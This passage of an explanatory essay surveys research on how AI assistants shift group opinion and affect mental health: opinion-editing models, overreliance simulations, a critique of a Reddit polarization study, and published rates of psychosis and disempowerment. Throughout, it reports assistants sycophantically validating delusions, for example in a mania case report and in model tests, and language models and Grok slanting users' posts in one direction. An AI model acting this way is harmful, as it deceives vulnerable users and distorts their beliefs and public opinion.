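The paper also compares one general assistant with specialized ones, each of which trains on the group that has direct evidence about its topic. The specialized assistants improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with a single general one worsens it on at least one. This result favours specialized assistants only if they learn from people with direct evidence. An assistant trained on sleep clinics' records might qualify, but one trained on a forum for supplement enthusiasts would lack that evidence despite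 being equally specialized.

These assistants pool evidence that people already have, but people may stop producing new evidence. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) finds that accurate personalized advice can replace so much human effort that a society's general knowledge eventually disappears.

### When AI edits what people tell each other

An assistant can affect people who never use it by changing the messages they receive. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinion expressed in one direction. Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism, whichever side the writer was on.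 This is almost the opposite of sycophancy, because the shift doesn't depend on what the user wants.

In their model of a social network, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the views they see from others. The AI edits those views before anyone sees them. If k is the weight that people give their original view and m is the share of an opinion that survives editing, then in a simple network

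long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − k) / (1 − m(1 − k))

The one-off bias is the average change from editing everyone's original opinion once. The loop gain is m(1 − k), because an edited opinion influences a reader, whose next post goes through the editor too. With m = 0.9 and k = 0.3, the long-run shift is 1.9 times the one-off bias. With the same m, it rises to 4.7 times if people are more easily influenced (k = 0.1) and falls to 0.6 times if they are stubborn (k = 0.6).

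Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran a simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them modeled as using Gemma to edit their posts. The average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The true effect would probably be smaller, because these simulated users accepted every edit and the simulation left out news and other outside events.

A company can create such a bias with a single instruction. The researchers tested X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses Grok to add context, on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported the writer's position about 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed a guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives". The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, but the result shows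 how easily a shared system could push all its users the same way.

### When other people stop checking

People also influence one another's habits. In Ahana Biswas's *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), 400 simulated people repeatedly choose whether to do a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check the answer first. Each option has a value:

- Working alone is worth the person's chance of success minus the effort.
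- Accepting the answer is worth their trust in the AI minus a small cost.
- Checking is worth the quality they expect after corrections minus the cost of the check.

In the model, people usually choose the most valuable option. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(θ × value), where θ measures how decisive they are. With θ = 10, they are 2.7 times as likely to choose an option worth 0.1 more than another. They then update their trust in the AI. Like real users, they learn more about its errors when they check.

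The study scores each wrong answer that someone accepts unchecked as 1 and each partly right one as 0.5, then averages the scores over all tasks. Average overreliance was 0.03 with a good AI and easy tasks, and about 0.30 with a poor AI and hard tasks. Biswas used these harder conditions to study the effect of other people.

When people only learned from one another's experience, overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31. Sharing beliefs brings people's beliefs closer together without changing the average. If one colleague trusts the AI at 40% and another at 80%, and both move to the midpoint, they end at 60%, which was already their average. The network's shape made almost no difference unless people adopted one another's opinions of the AI directly and the best-connected people had unusual opinions. When those people were cautious, overreliance fell to 0.27.

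The result changed when people could see others using unchecked answers. In this version, accepting an answer is worth more, by s times the share of a person's contacts who accepted one in the previous round. With s = 0.6, θ = 10 and half of the contacts accepting, the odds of accepting over each alternative are multiplied by 20. Overreliance rose to about 0.51, although the AI and the tasks stayed the same. People checked 0.2% of the time at s = 0.6, compared with 29% at s = 0.

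### The tipping point

A simpler version of the model shows how imitation could make a population tip suddenly. People choose only between accepting an answer unchecked and being careful, and care is better by an amount c if nobody else is accepting unchecked answers. The share who accept, u, then settles where

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

If u rises a little, the next round's share rises by θs × u(1 − u) times as much. This multiplier, the loop gain, is greatest when half the population accepts, where it equals θs/4. Two stable outcomes are possible only if the gain can exceed 1, so θs must be greater than 4.

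With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6, so the population can tip. But it has two stable states only if c is between about 0.26 and 0.34:

| Advantage of care, c | Share who end up accepting unchecked |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 7% or 93% |
| 0.4 | 2% |

At c = 0.3, a population will become careful if slightly less than half its members start out accepting answers without checking them, and will almost stop checking if slightly more than half do. A small fall in c, perhaps because checking takes a little longer, could make a careful population accept nearly everything, and it would not resume checking if c returned to its old value.

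The full simulation showed no such jump. Checking declined smoothly as s rose, and populations that started with high trust ended in the same state as those that started with low trust. Biswas explains that people in the full model differ in ability, trust and skill at checking, and tasks vary in difficulty. Each person's c is therefore different and changes over time, so people stop checking at different points instead of all at once. A gradual decline may be harder to notice than a sudden one.

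Biswas then tested three changes to the interface, starting from a population with s = 0.3 in which almost nobody checked. Regret is how much worse people's choices turned out, after costs, than their best options.

| Change | Tasks on which people checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Show people when others check | 100% | 0.07 |
| Weaken the influence of unchecked use by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
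| Cut the cost of checking by three-quarters | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checks visible reduced overreliance from 0.49 to zero, because people copied the checking they saw. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since Biswas made visible checking more than three times as influential as visible unchecked use. A weaker version brought only a partial recovery. Making checking easier did little by itself, because people still saw everyone else accepting the answers.

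None of these numbers come from real users. Many people talk to assistants in private and, like the supplement user, rarely see how others use theirs. Imitation is more likely in an office or classroom, where people see each other's AI-written work but not the checks behind it. Imitation could also make lock-in more likely, because people who stop checking collect less evidence of their own and give the assistant more weight, which raises the gain in Qiu and colleagues' loop.

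### Assumptions and outcomes

| Model | Assistant | New outside evidence | Influence of other people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and Jansson, no tailoring | Shared | None | Through the average opinion | Groups converge |
| Michaud and Jansson, strong tailoring | Personalized | None | Through the average opinion | Groups converge or stay split, depending on where they start |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Several, each with its own users | None | Through feedback to the same assistant | Assistants drift apart if users sort strongly enough |
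| Qiu and colleagues, gain below 1 | Shared | Continuous | Only through the assistant | Convergence on the truth |
| Qiu and colleagues, gain above 1 | Shared | Continuous | Only through the assistant | Lock-in, mostly on early evidence |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Shared | None after the start | Averaging of views | Convergence, with more distortion if retraining is fast |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Shared editor | None | Averaging of edited views | Average opinion shifts toward the editor's bias |
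| Biswas, shared experience | Shared | From tasks and checks | Learning from others' results | Similar levels of trust, overreliance about 0.30 |
| Biswas, visible unchecked use | Shared | Less, as checking declines | Imitation | Overreliance about 0.51 |
| Biswas, visible checking | Shared | More, as checking spreads | Imitation of careful users | Overreliance near zero if the influence is strong |

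## What large-scale data show about polarization and severe cases

Nobody has measured most of the inputs to the population models. But more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so any large effects on users might already show up in what people write or in how many become ill. Effects on typical users and on the rare user in crisis should be considered separately, because an assistant could moderate most people's politics and still help a few people lose touch with reality.

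### Chatbot answers and the political centre

On 28 March 2026 the *Financial Times* published John Burn-Murdoch's analysis "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". He relied on an earlier column for the claim about social media. For the claim about AI, he had language models simulate users and talk to the main chatbots about 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans.

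According to Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left*, half of the simulated users had no stated politics, and the other half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. YouGov polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer determined which chatbot each user talked to. Grok nudged users toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the centre-left. On average, users with extreme views moved toward the middle, even when the chatbot knew their politics.

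No real person's opinion changed in this analysis. As James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch calculated the shift with a fixed formula:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

The table applies it to two invented users on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

| | Left-wing user | Right-wing user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | −8 | 8 | 16 |
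| After a chatbot answers −2 to both | −6.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |
| After a chatbot answers −6 to one and 6 to the other | −7.6 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

The chatbot in the last row mostly agrees with each side, but the gap still shrinks. As in Conlon and Schwardmann's model, views move apart only if the chatbot exaggerates them, which is unlikely for people who start near the ends of the scale. The analysis therefore gives good evidence that chatbots' answers are milder than hardliners' opinions, but no evidence that hardliners accept those answers.

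Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight is arbitrary, since the experiments behind it used chatbots built to persuade. That objection affects the size of the shift but not its direction. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which seems unfair because the analysis used simulated users with personas. Still, a persona is a mild test of sycophancy, because models often start agreeing with a user only after many turns of argument. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment provides better support, since an ordinary assistant brought real people's choices closer together.

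### The case for expert influence

The philosopher Dan Williams has a broader reason to expect convergence. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Williams argues that social media helped populists by exposing voters to views from outside the elite, as Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media* reports, and that language models shift influence back toward experts because they can answer a person's particular question from a large store of knowledge, without losing patience with sceptics or talking down to them. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* mentions some supporting evidence, a 2024 study in which talking with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

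The argument works best when experts agree, the user asks a neutral question and the assistant keeps to its answer. Someone who asks whether the moon landings were faked will probably hear what historians think. The supplement user phrases her questions as a believer and asks about something researchers have hardly studied, so the assistant has little expert opinion to pull her toward and could easily repeat her own. Williams could therefore be right about conspiracy theories and vaccines while sycophancy still entrenches people's views of their health, their marriages and their business plans.

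According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, Williams also concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models might reduce the diversity of views. If so, a survey showing that views had converged could look healthy even if people were converging on the experts' mistakes.

### Political comments after ChatGPT's launch

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They measured the change from the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same dates a year earlier. This method, called difference-in-differences, should remove changes that happen every winter.

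They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by matching its phrases to those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counted as liberal, for example, and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. After the launch, liberal-leaning authors' comments became more liberal and conservative-leaning authors' comments became more conservative, each by about 0.003. Scores cluster so tightly that a shift of this size would push a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly more civil. Their average toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1 and predicts the share of readers who would call a comment toxic, fell by about 0.002 from a typical level of 0.173.

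Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to sycophancy. Replies that looked machine-written tended to lean toward the position of the post they answered. This reinforced views when people replied to their own side and moderated them when people replied to opponents, but the reinforcing effect was stronger.

The study has a flaw that could produce the same polarization even if ChatGPT had no effect. Wang and colleagues labelled authors as liberal or conservative from their comments between 1 June and 1 December 2021. That period includes the whole of the "before" period in the comparison year. Some authors would have earned their label by chance, because they happened to use liberal-sounding phrases that autumn, and their later comments would have drifted back to normal. Suppose a group of authors has no political lean at all but scored −0.003 by chance that autumn:

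| | Before 30 November | After 30 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, comparison year | −0.003 | 0 | +0.003 |
| 2022–23, ChatGPT's launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the first change from the second gives −0.003, the effect Wang and colleagues found for liberals. The same reasoning gives +0.003 for conservatives. Chance also affects the average more when someone comments rarely, and the measured polarization was about four times as large among less active liberal authors as among active ones.

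Wang and colleagues interpret that difference as a sign of ChatGPT use because the less active authors' comments also became longer and more predictable. They tested earlier, false launch dates and found no polarization. But those tests would probably miss this problem, because it looks like polarization only when the labelling period ends in the comparison year. Labelling authors only by their comments from June to August 2021 would avoid the problem.

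The software that identified machine-written comments is also questionable. It gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being written by a human, although three of the four periods in the sample came before ChatGPT's launch. The fall in toxicity doesn't depend on the political labels, so it may be more reliable. However, the US midterm elections took place three weeks before the launch, and arguments may have become less heated afterwards.

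Wang and colleagues caution that a change in comments does not necessarily mean a change in beliefs. The study is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT polarized anyone.

### Counting severe cases

The best-known collection of severe cases belongs to the Human Line Project, a Canadian organization that Etienne Brisson founded after an uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the British newspaper *The Observer*, reported 376 cases in April. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reported that the project had almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June. Most involved ChatGPT, and more came from men than from women. Brisson says that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy, so safeguards aimed at people who ask for therapy would come too late for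 most of these users.

The project can't provide a rate, because it counts only people who heard about it and decided to come forward. The roughly 70 cases it added between April and June could reflect new illness or greater publicity. *The Observer* also found at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases alleging deaths or serious psychiatric harm, but that number depends partly on who can find a lawyer or a journalist.

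OpenAI, which can search its users' conversations directly, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though some people may be in both groups. The second category is meant to cover attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

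OpenAI warned that these figures might change materially as its methods improved, and that its system flags some people wrongly in order to miss fewer real cases. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If 300 of every million users really showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a system that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would flag 240 real cases and about 500 false ones. The total of 740 per million is close to OpenAI's 700, but only about a third of the people flagged would be real cases.

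Outsiders can't check OpenAI's error rates. A member of the company's wellbeing council told *The Observer* that the council did not know how OpenAI had arrived at its estimate. Neither OpenAI's February 2026 update nor its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gave new prevalence figures. In the May update, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would keep short safety notes about serious risks so that it could detect danger that emerges over several conversations.

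### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's estimates in *Who's in Charge?* cover a wider range of problems. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows all of this, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause disempowerment, from none to severe.

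The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes conversations in which the assistant confirmed a delusion and ones in which it made up information. The researchers separately looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these lower bounds, since people who regret something may never return to the chat to say so.

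The ratings are approximate. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned them, and its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time. But the scale has only four levels, so many moderate cases could still have been rated severe. An initial screening step also discarded just over a tenth of the relevant conversations.

Several findings fit the feedback loop. Sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs. These conversations usually escalated, with users building on each confirmation. Signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or had become attached to it. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm.

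About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possible reason is a change in the kinds of people who leave ratings.

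### What the rates mean for a billion users

The table applies these rates to a billion weekly users. For Anthropic's figures, it assumes that each user has five conversations a week.

| Measure | Published rate | For a billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% of weekly users | 700,000 people |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment (OpenAI) | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.5 million people |
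| Severe potential to distort beliefs (Anthropic) | 0.076% of conversations | 3.8 million conversations a week |
| Signs of distorted beliefs (Anthropic) | 0.048% of conversations | 2.4 million conversations a week |

The number of people involved is hard to estimate from the number of conversations. The 2.4 million conversations in the last row would come from 2.4 million people if each had one, but from 120,000 if each had twenty. Claude's users may also differ from other people, since about 40% of the conversations were about software development. A chatbot that people use more for personal matters could have higher rates.

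Weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 700,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the annual total would be 700,000. If each episode lasted eight weeks and new people replaced those who recovered, there would be about 4.5 million new episodes a year.

### Why the counts don't identify the cause

Any group of a billion people includes many with psychosis or mania, whether or not they use a chatbot. If one person in 1,000 would show signs in a given week anyway, a billion users would include a million such people, more than OpenAI's rate implies. The harm assistants cause is the number of cases beyond those the same people would have had without them, which neither company has estimated.

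*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then moved on to personal questions. Over eight weeks he came to believe that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He entered hospital voluntarily, and seven months after leaving he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

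Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The order of events is consistent with this, and the lack of earlier illness makes it harder to argue that the chatbot only worsened an existing condition. But a first manic episode can begin without earlier illness, and early mania could itself make someone stay up all night typing to a chatbot. In that case, the assistant might have shaped or prolonged an episode it did not start.

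Researchers can find more cases by searching health records, but they can't easily use the records to tell these explanations apart. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) describes a study in which researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found some whose delusions appeared to have worsened with chatbot use. Such records include only what patients mentioned and clinicians wrote down.

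Tests of the assistants show that companies' choices affect how the assistants behave. *The Observer* reported that Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher, gave five models the same kind of increasingly delusional conversation. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro validated the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. Neither the test nor the estimate measured whether fewer people became ill.

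### How an average can hide a loop

As in the Facebook trials, an average can hide a strong effect on a few people. Suppose 99% of users have a loop gain of 0.2, which multiplies a small push toward certainty by 1.25, and 1% have a gain of 0.95, which multiplies it by 20. The average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.25 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.44. A researcher who assumed everyone was alike would infer a gain of about 0.3 and conclude the loop was weak. That conclusion would be right for almost all users but badly wrong for the 1% with high gain, who would number ten million in a population of a billion.

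A survey would have the same difficulty. Suppose people rate their certainty about something from 0 to 100, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. An assistant raises the certainty of 1% of users by 30 points and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by only 0.3 points, from 60 to 60.3. If researchers randomly assigned people to use the assistant or not, the number they would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect depends on what they compared:

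| Comparison between the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Average certainty in one survey | 70,000 |
| Average change between two surveys of the same people | 25,000 |
| Share of people who rose by at least 30 points between two surveys | 5,600 |

The last two rows assume that an unaffected person's answer varies between surveys with a standard deviation of 12 points. Following the same people makes the effect easier to detect because it removes differences that existed before the experiment. Counting large rises also helps because the effect is concentrated in a few people. Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial had 3,160 participants in total, so it would probably have missed such an effect even with the best of these comparisons.

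If the assistant affected only 0.07% of people, the share OpenAI estimated for psychosis and mania, the third comparison would need about 830,000 people in each group and the first about 14 million. Surveys of belief direction could miss the effect entirely, because people might become certain of opposite answers, as users did in the modelled spirals, without changing the average.

### The data that would be decisive

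Only the AI companies have samples that large. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI can follow an account over months and know which model it used, whether memory was on and how the answers changed. Public collections such as WildChat contain real conversations but don't record what users believed or what happened to them afterwards. Privacy restrictions limited even Anthropic's own researchers to analysing single conversations, so they could not see whether one person's conversations got worse over time.

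The most informative study would randomly vary the assistant's memory or sycophancy across millions of accounts and count how many users in each group later showed signs of delusion or extreme certainty. Human reviewers would need to check a sample of flagged and unflagged accounts to measure how often the detection system was wrong. A random subset of users could answer repeated surveys to measure changes in belief. To measure illness, researchers would need consenting users' health records from hospitals and health services. Meta's election studies are a precedent for working with outside academics.

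OpenAI could check its existing records to see whether the share of users with signs of mania or psychosis rose after the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and fell after the company withdrew it. The update was live for only a few days, which may be too short for many delusions to develop, so the final retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 could be a better test. If GPT-4o had been sustaining delusions, signs of them should have declined among its remaining users after they moved to a less sycophantic model, compared with similar users who had switched earlier. People who stopped using ChatGPT altogether would complicate the comparison, since OpenAI's data would not show whether they got better or worse.
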